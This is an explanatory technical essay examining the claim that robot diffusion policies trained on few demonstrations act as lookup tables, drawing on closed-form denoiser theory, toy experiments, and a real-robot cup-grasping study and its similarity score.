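# Do diffusion policies act as lookup tables of demonstrated robot actions?

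## Diffusion policies and the claim that they are lookup tables

A diffusion policy is a program that controls a robot by turning camera images into short sequences of movements. It starts with random numbers and removes noise step by step until a usable movement remains, much as an image generator turns static into a picture. Researchers use such policies mainly for manipulation tasks, such as grasping cups, folding shirts and pushing blocks into place. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Diffusion Policy* and reported an average improvement of 46.9% over the best earlier approaches across simulated benchmarks.

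Two years later, in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed that the explanation for that success is simple: a diffusion policy trained on a small set of demonstrations works as a lookup table. On their account, the policy finds the training image most similar to the current camera view and replays the movement that went with it. If they are right, a much simpler program could do the same job, and there is no reason to expect the robot to work out a new movement when a cup is somewhere no demonstrator put one.

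### One control cycle

Diffusion policies learn by behaviour cloning. People steer the robot through a task many times, a computer records the camera images and the commands that followed them, and a neural network learns to predict the commands from the images. This is ordinary supervised learning, except that the network's outputs determine what it sees next. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) explains that a small error moves the robot into a slightly unfamiliar situation, where the next error is likely to be larger, until the robot has drifted far from anything in the demonstrations.

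One common remedy is to predict at once a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk. If the policy makes one decision every eight time steps instead of every step, it has fewer chances to drift.

In most of the simulated tasks that Chi and colleagues used, a control cycle runs as follows. The policy takes in the two most recent time steps of camera images, along with the robot's pose. A separate image encoder for each camera compresses each picture into a vector that preserves where things are in the picture, and the policy joins these vectors into one description of the observation. It then draws random noise in the shape of 16 future actions, each of which is a target pose for the gripper. A second network receives the noisy actions, the description of the observation and the number of the current denoising step, and it estimates the noise. The policy subtracts part of that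 estimate and repeats:

A(k−1) = α · [A(k) − γ · ε(O, A(k), k) + fresh noise]

Here A(k) is the action chunk with k denoising steps still to go, O is the encoded observation, ε is the network's noise estimate, and α and γ are constants from a fixed schedule. After 100 denoising steps in simulation, or 16 on the real robots, the chunk is clean. The robot executes eight of the chunk's 16 actions, then repeats the process with new images. Eight worked best for most of the tasks tested. Executing fewer made consecutive movements inconsistent, and executing more made the robot slow to react.

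During training, the program adds a known amount of noise to a recorded chunk, and the same network predicts that noise given the matching observation. The loss is the mean squared error of the prediction. It does not measure whether the robot completes the task.

Several policies related to the diffusion policy matter for the debate. A flow policy also starts from noise, but it learns a velocity field that carries the noise towards an action. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) uses nine steps to follow this field in most of its experiments. A regression policy skips the noise and predicts one chunk directly, having been trained to minimise the squared distance between its prediction and the recorded chunk. ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), which Zhao and colleagues introduced, also predicts chunks and uses an extra variable to capture differences in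 style between demonstrations, but it fixes that variable at zero when the robot runs. Vision-language-action models, such as π0 and GR00T, take written instructions as well as images. Many contain an action expert, a component that generates the actions, often by diffusion or flow matching.

### The puzzle of useful overfitting

He and colleagues start by noting that a typical diffusion policy learns from 50 to 200 demonstrations but has over 100 million parameters, about as many as image generators that learn from billions of pictures.

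In the original work, the convolutional version's denoising network had 256 million parameters for most simulated tasks and 67 million on the real robots, while a transformer version often had only 9 million. Policies that used cameras had at least 22 million more for the image encoders. Even at the smaller sizes, the parameters far outnumber the recorded action values. In the real-world version of Push-T, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the 136 demonstrations lasted about 20 seconds each, at ten commands per second and two coordinates per command. They contained roughly 55,000 numbers in total, while the convolutional policy had some 89 million parameters. A network of that size could memorize its demonstrations, although this alone doesn't show that it does.

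Machine learning practitioners normally hold back some data and stop training when the loss on that data begins to rise, because this usually means the network is fitting accidents of its training data. Diffusion policies are trained far past this point. Chi and colleagues trained their image-based simulation policies for 3,000 passes through the data, and on the real robots they generally used the last checkpoint.

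He and colleagues tested the textbook practice of saving a policy when its validation loss is lowest. They held out a third of their data and tracked the validation loss and the error of the predicted actions on the training demonstrations. The validation loss reached its minimum at around step 650, when the mean squared error on the training actions was still about 1,800 and had not converged. A policy saved at that point could not reproduce even the movements it had trained on. They conclude that overfitting is necessary for accurate movement.

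That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The experiment shows that validation loss is a poor signal for when to stop training, since it starts rising before the network has learned to produce accurate actions, but it doesn't show what the network learns afterwards. A network that was slowly learning to compute a grasp from the cup's position might also need many more steps to become precise. Validation loss and robot performance can also diverge, because the loss penalises every departure from the motion a person recorded, whereas, as Pan and colleagues point out, a controller only needs some action that leads to success.

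Not every policy trained on little data needs this treatment. Zhao and colleagues chose the ACT checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and still reached 80–90% success on tasks such as slotting in a battery, with about 50 demonstrations. The robots and tasks differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the puzzle is related to diffusion training in particular and not just to small datasets.

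### The lookup hypothesis

He and colleagues argue that diffusion policies "essentially memorize an action lookup table—and this is beneficial." They propose that at run time the policy finds the closest training image in a latent space (the space of vectors into which the network compresses its observations) and recalls the action sequence paired with that image. On their account, the policy can move differently on different runs from the same starting point because random noise changes which stored sequence it recalls.

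Memorization is a defect in image generation because it can leak private pictures or reproduce copyrighted ones, but there is nothing wrong with a robot reproducing a competent human movement. According to He and colleagues, a robot's inputs are rich while its range of sensible outputs is narrow, and a few dozen demonstrations are too sparse for a network to learn how actions should vary between them. Repeating a movement that a person has already carried out successfully may therefore be safer than generating a new one from too little data. The robot can still react to changes because it receives new observations frequently.

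He, Liu and colleagues do not claim that diffusion models can only memorize. In a toy experiment, they trained a denoising network with about 9.5 million parameters on 20 points from the outline of a star, and its outputs landed on those 20 points. With 100,000 points, the same kind of network traced the whole outline. On an ellipse with few training points, it filled in short stretches where the points were close together but failed across larger gaps. The toy network took no observations as input, so the experiment illustrates copying of outputs but does not test the matching step. The results do limit the hypothesis to sparse data, and the workshop version of the paper describes memorization and generalization as ends of a spectrum. The conference version, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* (2026), narrows the claim further, reporting that ACT and GR00T interpolate between demonstrated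 actions when trained on the same data.

### Three accounts of what the policy computes

One can defend or attack the claim that diffusion policies are lookup tables by changing what "lookup table" means, so it helps to specify what the policy would output under each meaning. Suppose the training data pair observations o₁, o₂, … with recorded action chunks A₁, A₂, …, and the robot now faces a new observation o.

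In replay, the policy finds the single training observation nearest to o in its latent space and outputs that observation's action chunk nearly unchanged. He and colleagues state the lookup hypothesis this way.

**Blending.** The policy finds a few near neighbours and outputs a weighted average of their chunks, with more weight on closer ones. Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, built a robot controller that does this openly, one action at a time. If dᵢ is the distance from the new image to neighbour i, the output is

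â = Σ exp(−dᵢ) · aᵢ / Σ exp(−dᵢ)

This formula reduces to replay when the sum has only one neighbour, and approaches replay when one neighbour is far closer than the others. The difference between the two accounts therefore depends on how sharply the weights fall off with distance.

**Computation.** The policy extracts variables that describe the scene, such as the position of the cup, and applies a learned rule to them. No stored chunk takes part. Chi and colleagues work through a simple case in which the demonstrator follows a linear rule, a = −Ks, where s is the state of the system and K is a fixed matrix. For a chunk of one action, the best possible denoiser is

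ε(s, a, k) = (a + Ks) / σₖ

where σₖ sets the noise scale at step k, and denoising ends at a = −Ks for every s, whether or not that state occurred in a demonstration. The derivation shows that a denoising network is able to represent a rule of this kind. It assumes a denoiser that has recovered the demonstrator's rule across all states, however, and a finite set of demonstrations doesn't by itself force a network to do so.

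If people have demonstrated grasps at 0 cm and 10 cm along a line and the cup stands at 4 cm, replay sends the gripper to 0 cm, the nearer of the two (assuming that distance in the latent space follows distance on the table). As the cup moves toward 10 cm, the target stays at 0 cm until about the halfway mark and then jumps to 10 cm. Close to that mark, the random noise may determine which position the robot picks.

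Blending sends the gripper somewhere in between, though not necessarily to the cup. The formula above gives a target of about 1.2 cm if one centimetre on the table corresponds to one unit of latent distance, and about 4.5 cm if it corresponds to a tenth of a unit. A blend can also fail badly when the two demonstrations differ in kind. For example, if one path passes to the left of an obstacle and the other to the right, their average runs into it.

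Computation sends the gripper to 4 cm, to the extent that the network has learned the rule accurately.

| Account | Cup at 4 cm | Cup at 5 cm | Cup at 12 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0 cm | 0 or 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Blending | between 0 and 10 cm, depending on the weights | 5 cm | no further than 10 cm |
| Computation | 4 cm | 5 cm | 12 cm, if the rule holds beyond the demonstrations |

As the middle column shows, placing a cup exactly halfway between two demonstrations can distinguish replay from blending and computation, but it can't distinguish those two from each other, because both send the gripper to the same place. Separating them requires an off-centre position or, better, one outside the demonstrated range, which no weighted average of stored targets can reach. In their own cup experiment, He and colleagues report that the policy's output closely matched one of the neighbouring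 demonstrations, as expected under replay.

### Generalization in the key and in the value

A lookup table stores values under keys, as a dictionary lists definitions under headwords. In a robot's lookup table, the key is the representation the policy uses to match observations, and the value is the stored action chunk.

A policy can generalize in either the key or the value. It generalizes in the key if it still matches the scene to the right training image when the lighting changes or a hammer appears beside the cup. It generalizes in the value if, when the cup stands somewhere new, it outputs an action chunk that no demonstration contains. He and colleagues deny that policies trained on small datasets generalize in the value, but their hypothesis depends on generalization in the key, since no live camera image ever matches a stored one pixel for pixel.

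A lookup table can generalize a good deal through its key, the image representation used to find similar demonstrations. To separate representation from action selection, Pari and colleagues trained an image encoder without action labels, then took actions from a weighted average over 71 door-opening demonstrations. Their robot succeeded in 40% of trials in new scenes, against 3.3% for their strongest comparison method. Each movement command was a scaled blend of recorded ones, so the robot generalized to new doors mainly through the encoder's measure of image similarity.

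The distinction between keys and values also limits what some evidence can prove. A policy that copes with clutter or shadows may have robust keys and fixed values, so its robustness doesn't count against replay. Neither does finding that a network's internal representation tracks the position of the cup, because that position would be an excellent key for looking up a stored action. To show that the policy computes its action, one would have to show that the cup's position continuously changes the output chunk, rather than only selecting which stored chunk to replay.

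### How stored chunks can make a new trajectory

Diffusion policies sometimes carry out sequences of actions that nobody demonstrated, which seems at first to show that they don't just replay demonstrations. In a Push-T trial, Chi and colleagues moved the block after the robot had finished pushing it onto the target and set off for its final resting zone. The robot turned around, pushed the block back onto the target and set off again. In another task, the robot had to turn a mug upside down, and when it dropped the mug it sometimes picked it up and tried again. Neither sequence had been demonstrated, and Chi and colleagues took the Push-T result as a sign that the policy may be able to generate new behaviour.

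But replay concerns single chunks, and a trajectory consists of many. The table holds a chunk for every moment of the 136 Push-T demonstrations, about 27,000 overlapping chunks at ten per second. The robot executed six actions per cycle in this task and took about 23 seconds on average, so a typical run involves about 38 lookups, and each can retrieve a chunk from a different demonstration. These chunks can therefore combine into a path that no demonstrator took. When someone moves the block off target, for example, the next camera image resembles an earlier moment in a demonstration rather than the end, and the chunk stored for that moment pushes the block.

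The action format may help replayed chunks fit together. Chi and colleagues' policies worked best when each action was a target position rather than a velocity. If a replayed chunk consists of target positions from the original demonstration, a gripper that has strayed a little will move back onto the demonstrated path as it follows them, whereas replayed velocities would carry the error along. Chi and colleagues note that position control suffers less from compounding errors and offer this as a likely reason for its better performance, but they did not test it in terms of replay.

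New observations can also correct a poor first lookup. The robot that heads for 0 cm when the cup is at 4 cm takes new images partway through its approach, and a camera on its wrist may show the cup off to one side. If a demonstration contains a similar view, the next chunk may move the gripper closer to the cup. Success at an undemonstrated position is therefore weak evidence against replay, particularly when the demonstrations are closely spaced or the gripper is wide.

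Failures don't settle the question either. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* that policies that see only a short history can get stuck repeating the same failing motion. Chi and colleagues saw this when their two-armed robot missed its first grasp of a rolled-up mat. A lookup table would repeat the motion because the same view returns the same chunk of actions, but so would a policy that computed each action from the mat's position and had no memory of having just failed.

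It is therefore useful to compare demonstrations with the chunk that the policy predicts from one observation, before the robot executes any of it. Even the executed motion can mislead, because a policy may combine several predictions. ACT, for instance, predicts a new chunk at every time step and averages the overlapping predictions, so the arm could follow a path found in no demonstration even if each predicted chunk were an exact copy.

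## What a perfectly trained denoiser would output

For a finite dataset, researchers can write the best possible denoiser as a formula, called the closed-form denoiser, without training a network. A model that generates images or actions from noise alone will end up copying its training data if it trains for long enough, because a model that follows the formula exactly can output nothing else. This argument is incomplete for a robot policy, because a policy also takes in a camera view, and the view at run time almost never exactly matches one from the demonstrations.

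### The closed-form denoiser

During training, a model that receives no observation gets a noisy chunk x, which is a recorded chunk Aᵢ plus Gaussian noise of size σ. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean chunk, because subtracting the noise from x leaves the clean chunk. Any recorded chunk could have produced the same x, given the right noise, so no single guess is correct every time. The guess with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the recorded chunks, weighted by the probability that each one produced x.

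Gu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, derive this optimum. For noise of this kind it is

D(x, σ) = Σ wᵢ Aᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖x − Aᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − Aⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The weights add up to one, and a recorded chunk has more weight the closer it lies to x. This difference in weight grows as the noise level σ falls. Suppose the dataset holds only two actions, each a single number, −1 and +1, and the noisy action is at 0.3. When σ is 1, +1 has only 1.8 times the weight of −1, and the denoiser's estimate is 0.29. When σ is 0.5, the ratio is 11 to 1 and the estimate is 0.83. When σ is 0.2, the ratio exceeds three million to one and the estimate is almost exactly +1.

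Sampling runs from high noise to low noise, so it starts by moving towards a blend of the data and ends on one training point. Gu and colleagues prove that as the last noise level approaches zero, the output becomes the nearest training point, whether or not the sampler adds fresh noise at each step. The closed-form solution for flow matching also reproduces only training samples, according to a result by Bertrand and colleagues cited in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026).

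Gu and colleagues also show that the training loss equals the average squared distance between the network and the closed-form denoiser, plus a constant. Each drop in the loss therefore brings the network closer, on average, to a denoiser that copies training data. But the average covers only noisy versions of the training data. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) describes an argument that most of a sampler's path lies outside the regions these noisy versions occupy, so a trained model has to extrapolate for much of it.

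### Adding the observation

A policy's denoiser has a third input, the observation o. Gu and colleagues work out the optimum for image models that receive a class label, and the change is small: the average now includes only the training images with that label. For a robot, the observation takes the place of the label. Two camera frames hardly ever agree in every pixel, so each recorded observation normally comes with just one recorded chunk, and the average has a single term:

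D(x, σ, oᵢ) = Aᵢ

A perfectly trained denoiser given a training observation outputs the action chunk recorded with that observation, regardless of the noisy chunk and noise level it receives. The policy therefore outputs the recorded chunk whatever random numbers it starts from.

The ideal policy would always repeat the demonstrated action on a training frame, even though one of the main selling points of diffusion policies is their ability to represent several ways of doing a task. If one person steered left around an obstacle and another steered right, their camera frames differed at least slightly, so the ideal policy goes left on the first frame and right on the second. It can choose at random between left and right only on a frame that matches neither recording exactly. That randomness must come from how the policy treats similar observations, because the training data contain only one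 action for each frame.

Pfrommer, Dou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your Conditional Diffusion Model Actually Denoising?* that minimising the loss splits into a separate problem for each value of the condition. The loss has no term for an observation outside the dataset, such as a new camera image, so every possible output for that observation fits the loss equally well.

For example, Chi and colleagues analysed a linear demonstrator that followed the rule a = −Ks. A denoiser that has learned this rule estimates the noise as (x + Ks) / σ, while one that has only stored the recorded action Aᵢ for state sᵢ estimates it as (x − Aᵢ) / σ. Because Aᵢ = −Ksᵢ, the two estimates are identical at every demonstrated state. Both denoisers can therefore reach the lowest possible training loss, and they differ only at states outside the demonstrations.

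Overfitting therefore means something different for a diffusion policy than for an image generator without inputs. Such a generator must underfit its training data to produce anything new. Pfrommer and colleagues argue that a model that takes an input can overfit its training data and still generalize to new inputs. We would expect the long training runs that He and colleagues describe if diffusion policies were lookup tables, but they aren't evidence for that account over the others.

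Gu and colleagues showed that unique inputs strongly encourage copying. They trained an image model on the 50,000 small photographs of the CIFAR-10 training set, and none of its outputs were copies. When they gave each photograph a unique label unrelated to its content and trained again, more than 65% of the outputs were copies. They counted an output as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. In a smaller test with 5,000 photographs, sorting them at random into 1,000 classes raised the copying rate from about 10% to over 90%.

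Like these labels, each of a robot's camera frames is unique, so the experiment is good evidence that a diffusion policy can store its training chunks and return them when it receives the matching frames. But the model only received labels it had trained on, and arbitrary labels have no halfway points, whereas a cup can stand halfway between two demonstrated positions.

### A worked example with two demonstrations

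To get an output for a new observation, one has to assume something about how nearby demonstrations bear on it. Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, do this with a kernel, a function that gives each demonstration less influence the further its observation lies from the current one. Their denoiser is still a weighted average of stored chunks, but the weights now depend on two distances:

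wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖x − Aᵢ‖² / 2σ² − ‖o − oᵢ‖² / 2h²)

The first term compares the noisy chunk with the stored chunk, as before. The second compares the current observation with the stored observation, and the bandwidth h sets how different the two can be before the demonstration has little influence. The noise level σ shrinks during sampling, while h stays fixed.

Suppose a person demonstrated the action −1 at observation 0 and the action +1 at observation 1, and the robot faces observation 0.4. The squared distances to the two observations are 0.16 and 0.36. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the observation term favours the first demonstration by e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, so the policy will almost always return −1, as a lookup table would. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the ratio is only about 1.5 to 1, which gives weights of roughly 0.6 and 0.4.

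With the wider bandwidth, the diffusion sampler's estimate of the clean action is near the weighted mean, 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (+1) = −0.2, only at the start, when the noise is so large that x carries almost no information about which action lies underneath. As the noise falls, the action term grows without limit and outweighs the observation's 1.5 to 1 preference. The sampler therefore does not output −0.2, as a program that averaged the stored actions directly with these weights would. The table gives the denoiser's estimates for a bandwidth of 0.5.

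| Noise level σ | Estimate when x = 0.3 | Estimate when x = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | −0.89 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Each run ends at +1 or −1, depending on whether it drifts to the positive or negative side. Over many runs, about 60% end at −1 and 40% at +1. The mean action is −0.2, but no single run produces it.

Pari and colleagues' door-opening robot outputs a weighted average directly, so flatter weights mean more blending. In this sampler, flatter weights only change the odds of returning each stored chunk. A policy could therefore be quite poor at identifying which demonstration matches the scene and still replay a single demonstration almost perfectly. This random choice among stored chunks is also how He and colleagues explain why a diffusion policy behaves differently from run to run.

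To get actions between the stored ones, Mishra and Manchester add a second kind of smoothing. Before computing the weights, they nudge x by random amounts of typical size τ, then average the results over many nudges. When x lies near the boundary between two stored actions, some nudged copies fall on each side, so the estimate stays in between. In the example above, as the noise vanishes, the sampler settles at the midpoint of the two actions only if τ is more than about 0.8, or 40% of the gap between them. With τ at 0.5, runs still split into two groups, ending near −0.94 and +0.94. The same amount of smoothing can therefore merge stored actions that lie close together and leave distant ones separate.

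The output stays within the range of the stored actions, however large τ is. Mishra and Manchester list this as a limitation of the method, but they consider it mild for robots because an average of sensible commands is often sensible too. Their policy can replay or blend stored actions, but it can't extend a rule to a cup beyond the last demonstrated position. They still found the policy competitive with trained networks on most of the simulated tasks they tried, all of which supplied object positions instead of images.

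They also report that their policy copies where demonstrations are sparse, because the nearest one gets most of the weight, and smooths where several similar observations lie close together. Whether data count as sparse depends on the bandwidth and on how one measures the distance between observations. This is a serious problem for raw images, which have so many dimensions that all points end up nearly the same distance apart. A network has to learn a useful measure of similarity, and we can't predict from the closed-form denoiser what it will learn.

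### Another way to fill the gap

A neural network need not behave like this kernel. For every noisy input and noise level, the ideal denoiser returns −1 at observation 0 and +1 at observation 1. If the network's output changes linearly between the two, it returns −0.2 at observation 0.4 at every noise level, so every run ends at −0.2.

This network fits the two demonstrations perfectly, as a narrow kernel does, but at o = 0.4 it never outputs a stored action. It outputs −0.2, the same action as the linear rule a = 2o − 1. The kernel gives each stored action a probability, and the sampler ends at one of them. The straight-line network instead averages the denoiser outputs for the two demonstrations, so the sampler always ends at the same action in between. A third network might output −1 until about halfway and then switch sharply to +1, which would make it a lookup table in the strict sense.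 The kernel and both networks have the same training loss.

Pfrommer and colleagues offer some evidence that trained networks do mix denoisers. They trained models to generate handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and paths through a maze, each conditioned on a continuous variable such as the end point of the path. If such a model were a true denoiser for its own outputs, a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step and one that adds none should produce the same range of results. The results consistently differed. Larger networks and more training data (up to 60,000 digits) did little to reduce the deviation from true denoising. They attribute the deviation to a bias towards outputs that vary smoothly with the condition, which leads the network to combine the denoising directions for nearby training conditions. They call this "self-guidance" and prove that it can happen under certain assumptions.

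Their result weakens the argument that a well-fitted policy must return stored chunks for new observations. How much it weakens that argument for robots is uncertain, because none of their three main datasets involved a policy that takes in camera images, and smoothing matters only if it reaches from one demonstration to the next. If the demonstrated cups stood ten centimetres apart, a network that smoothed over a millimetre of cup movement would still act as a lookup table for most cup positions.

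### Why trained image models don't just copy

Most large image generators rarely copy their training data, even though the closed-form denoiser does. The explanations researchers have proposed for this difference help show how closely a robot policy is likely to match the closed-form denoiser.

One explanation is that the network is too small for its dataset. Gu and colleagues trained models on subsets of CIFAR-10 for ten times the usual number of passes. With 1,000 images, over 90% of outputs were copies, but with 5,000 the model still failed to reproduce many of its training images. When they made the network two and a half times wider, the largest dataset that still gave 90% copies grew from about 1,000 images to about 5,000. Adding layers did not raise this limit steadily. Shrinking the images from 32 pixels a side to 8 raised it to about 8,000.

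If the effect of picture size carries over to robots, action chunks should be easy to memorize because they are small. A chunk of 16 two-dimensional positions in Push-T contains 32 numbers, compared with 192 in an 8-by-8 colour picture and 3,072 in a full CIFAR-10 image. But movements differ from photographs in many ways besides size, so the effect may not carry over.

The network's design also matters. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), as summarised by Gu and colleagues, studied two restrictions built into convolutional networks. Such a network cleans up each part of a picture by looking mainly at its surroundings (locality), and it applies the same operation everywhere (equivariance). It therefore can't compare the whole picture with whole training images, and it may combine patches from several of them into something new. Kamb and Ganguli's modified formula, which includes these restrictions, generalizes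 much as trained networks do, but it doesn't fully capture networks with self-attention, which relates distant parts of the picture. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, found that networks with a variety of architectures similarly tend to use local operations. They combined many small closed-form denoisers, each working on part of the image, and matched the networks' outputs more closely than earlier methods had.

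In a robot policy, the denoising network works on a short series of movements, called a chunk, instead of a picture. Locality could then mean that the network joins the start of one recorded movement to the end of another within a single chunk. That would differ from replay, but it is hard to tell from studies of photographs how often it happens.

Networks also tend to learn smooth functions, whereas the closed-form denoiser changes abruptly at low noise. Scarvelis and colleagues, whose method Mishra and Manchester adapted, showed that smoothing the formula is enough to make it produce averages of nearby training points. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) cites findings that smoothing makes diffusion models interpolate between clusters of training data. Averaging photographs pixel by pixel usually gives a poor photograph, so averaging can't fully explain the images that diffusion models generate.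 It may explain more about robot actions, because their averages are often usable.

The last explanation is training time. Bonnaire and colleagues (2025) and Favero and colleagues (2025) found that a diffusion model first learns to produce good new samples and starts to copy its training data only much later. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) explains this delay in the simplified network that Bonnaire and colleagues analysed. The loss curves steeply along some directions in weight space and is nearly flat along others, and the time training takes to settle along a direction is inversely proportional to the curvature. Generalization happens on the fast timescale of the steep directions, and memorization on the slow timescale of the flat ones. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), models trained on artificial data went through the same two phases, and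 the interval before copying began was shorter for larger models, up to a certain size.

In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) consider it essentially settled that large image models don't memorize because training ends before copying begins. The number of training steps before copying begins grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so training on a large dataset ends long before that point. In their own models, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, larger datasets delayed memorization and larger networks hastened it, as expected. However, *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* calls it unresolved whether diffusion models truly generalize at all.

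If the time to memorization grows in proportion to the dataset, then, for a fixed batch size, a policy makes about the same number of passes through the data before it starts copying, whatever the dataset's size. Robot policies often train for thousands of passes, and in He and colleagues' early-stopping test the validation loss began to rise after only a few hundred steps. Marion and Wu say memorization begins when test loss diverges from training loss. By that standard, He and colleagues' policy began to memorize very early in training.

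So the things that keep image generators from copying are mostly weak or absent in a policy trained on a few dozen demonstrations. The network is large, its output is small, training is long and every input is unique. Such a policy very likely comes close to reproducing the recorded chunk when the cup stands exactly where a demonstrator put it. The theory of image memorization is much less useful for predicting what the policy does when the cup is between two demonstrated positions, since most of that theory concerns models with no input or only a class label.

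### The star experiment

In He and colleagues' star experiment, a large network copied its training points when it had few and traced the star's outline when it had many. They also trained a small network, which produced erratic outputs from few points and something like a hexagon from many. They compare diffusion policies to the large network trained on few points, and image generators to the large network trained on many.

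"Few" means different things in the two 2025 versions of the paper. In the May version, the small dataset has 20 points and the small network has about 146 parameters. In the workshop version, those numbers are 3,000 and about 400. He and colleagues draw the same conclusion in both versions and don't explain the change.

The version with 20 points gives clearer evidence of copying than the version with 3,000, because its points are farther apart. A star drawn 10 cm wide would have an outline roughly 35 to 40 cm long. Twenty points would lie about 2 cm apart on average, so one could easily see whether an output fell on a point or between two. With 3,000 points, the average spacing would be little more than a tenth of a millimetre, and one would need to measure distances to tell a network that copied from one that interpolated perfectly along the outline.

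He and colleagues conclude from the ellipse, whose denser stretches the network filled in, that memorization "is not absolute" and that models may interpolate where the data are locally dense. This fits the two-action example, in which a fixed amount of smoothing merges neighbouring actions but not distant ones, so the spacing of demonstrations matters at least as much as their number. Fifty demonstrations with a cup placed within a small square might be dense enough for interpolation, while fifty spread over a whole table might not be.

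The toy network also faces a different problem from a policy's because it takes no observation. Its optimal denoiser is a weighted average over all 20 points, whereas a policy's optimal denoiser at a training observation has only one chunk to return. The gaps in the toy are between outputs, so they differ from the gaps between observations that matter for a policy. The experiment does show that a large network trained by gradient descent on few points can come close to the closed-form denoiser, which isn't obvious from the formula alone.

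The toy would be closer to the hypothesis if the network took a position along the outline as its input. One could train it on 20 pairs of positions and points, then test it at positions in between. As the input changed, a lookup table would return one of the 20 stored points and jump to the next about halfway between their positions, while the output of a network that interpolates would move steadily along the outline.

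## How closely policy outputs copy the demonstrations

The training loss doesn't determine what a policy does when a cup stands between two demonstrated positions, so finding out requires putting a cup there and comparing the policy's output with the demonstrations. He and colleagues did this with a real robot arm and made a similar comparison in two simulated tasks. They summarized each comparison as a similarity score, which equals 1 when the output exactly repeats a demonstration. A score near 1 can be good evidence of copying or no evidence, depending on where the cup stood.

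### Thirty cups and an empty square

For the real-robot experiment, a person demonstrated how to grasp a cup at 30 positions, spaced evenly across the workspace except for an empty square in the middle. The demonstrator wore reflective markers on the palm and fingers, and a motion-capture system turned the hand's movements into commands for the robot arm. A fixed external camera and a camera on the robot's wrist recorded the scene. He et al. trained a diffusion policy on both views, using the standard code released by Chi et al.

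The training data contained only one demonstration per cup position. With several, the policy might have followed different ones on different runs, which would have made its outputs harder to interpret. But using only one also makes memorization more likely. A recorded motion depends partly on where the cup stood and partly on how the person's hand happened to move that time. Several recordings at the same position would have differed in these accidental details, which could have helped the network learn to ignore them. A single recording provides little information about which details matter.

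First, He and colleagues tested the policy with the cup at each of the 30 trained positions. The policy reproduced the matching demonstration every time, and the robot completed every grasp. They then ran four harder tests and wrote down what they would expect from a policy that generalizes its actions.

| Test | Expected of a policy that generalizes | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cup evenly between trained positions | Interpolated actions | Close match to one of the four nearest demonstrations |
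| Cup moved slowly across the empty square | Some interpolation, with worse performance in the middle | Close resemblance to demonstrations |
| Cup moved off the grid and out of the fixed camera's view | Performance that worsens with distance | Close resemblance to demonstrations |
| Cup at a trained position, with distractors | Performance that worsens as distractors grow more severe, and erratic motion for the cat and dog | Close resemblance to demonstrations, often the same one or two |

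The distractors included a roll of tape, a hammer and lighting that cast unfamiliar shadows. In the most extreme cases, He and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or dog. They conclude that all four expectations were wrong and that the policy almost exactly reproduced a training sequence every time.

Even if they had come true, some of these expectations would not have shown whether the policy replays demonstrations or computes its actions. A policy that replays demonstrations would also perform worse as the cup moved away from the grid, because it would keep reaching for a demonstrated position. And a policy that computes its actions from the cup's position might ignore a hammer completely. He and colleagues also stress that their score measures how closely an action resembles the demonstrations, not how good the action is, so it can't show whether performance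 worsened.

The test at the edge of the grid is also hard to interpret because once the cup leaves the fixed camera's view, even a policy that computes grasps loses its main source of information about where the cup is. The useful part of the test is just past the last demonstrated position, while the cup is still in view. There, only a policy that had learned the right rule could reach further than the demonstrator did. He et al. describe the whole movement together, so it's hard to know how much evidence this part provides.

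The first two tests are more informative because a policy that replays demonstrations and one that interpolates between them would produce different motions when the cup is placed between demonstrated positions. Telling them apart requires knowing how far a copied motion and an interpolated motion would each lie from the demonstrations.

### How the similarity score works

To compute the score, He and colleagues find the two training sequences closest to the policy's output. If A₁ is the closest and A₂ the second closest, the score is

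S = 1 − d(output, A₁) / d(A₁, A₂)

where d is the average straight-line distance between matching points on two paths. An exact copy of A₁ scores 1. An output halfway between A₁ and A₂ scores 0.5.

Dividing by the distance between the two demonstrations makes the score relative to their spacing. An output that misses the closest demonstration by 2 mm scores 0.98 if the two are 10 cm apart, but 0.8 if they are 1 cm apart. A high score in a widely spaced dataset can therefore reflect a larger physical error than a lower score in a dense one.

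He and colleagues don't compare their scores with those of an interpolating policy, but we can calculate those if we assume that the right trajectory shifts in proportion to the cup's position. Moving the cup a quarter of the way towards the next demonstrated position then moves every point of the path a quarter of the way towards the next demonstrated path. Under this assumption, replay gets 1 everywhere and a perfect interpolator gets the following scores.

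| Position of the cup | Score of a perfect interpolator |
|---|---|
| At a trained position | 1 |
| A quarter of the way between two neighbours | 0.75 |
| Halfway between two neighbours | 0.5 |
| At the centre of four neighbours | 0.29 |
| Average along a line between two neighbours | 0.75 |
| Average over a square grid | 0.62 |

When demonstrations are evenly spaced along a line, the distance to the nearest one ranges from zero to half the spacing and averages a quarter of it. On a square grid, the distance averages about 0.38 of the spacing and reaches 0.71 at the centre of a cell.

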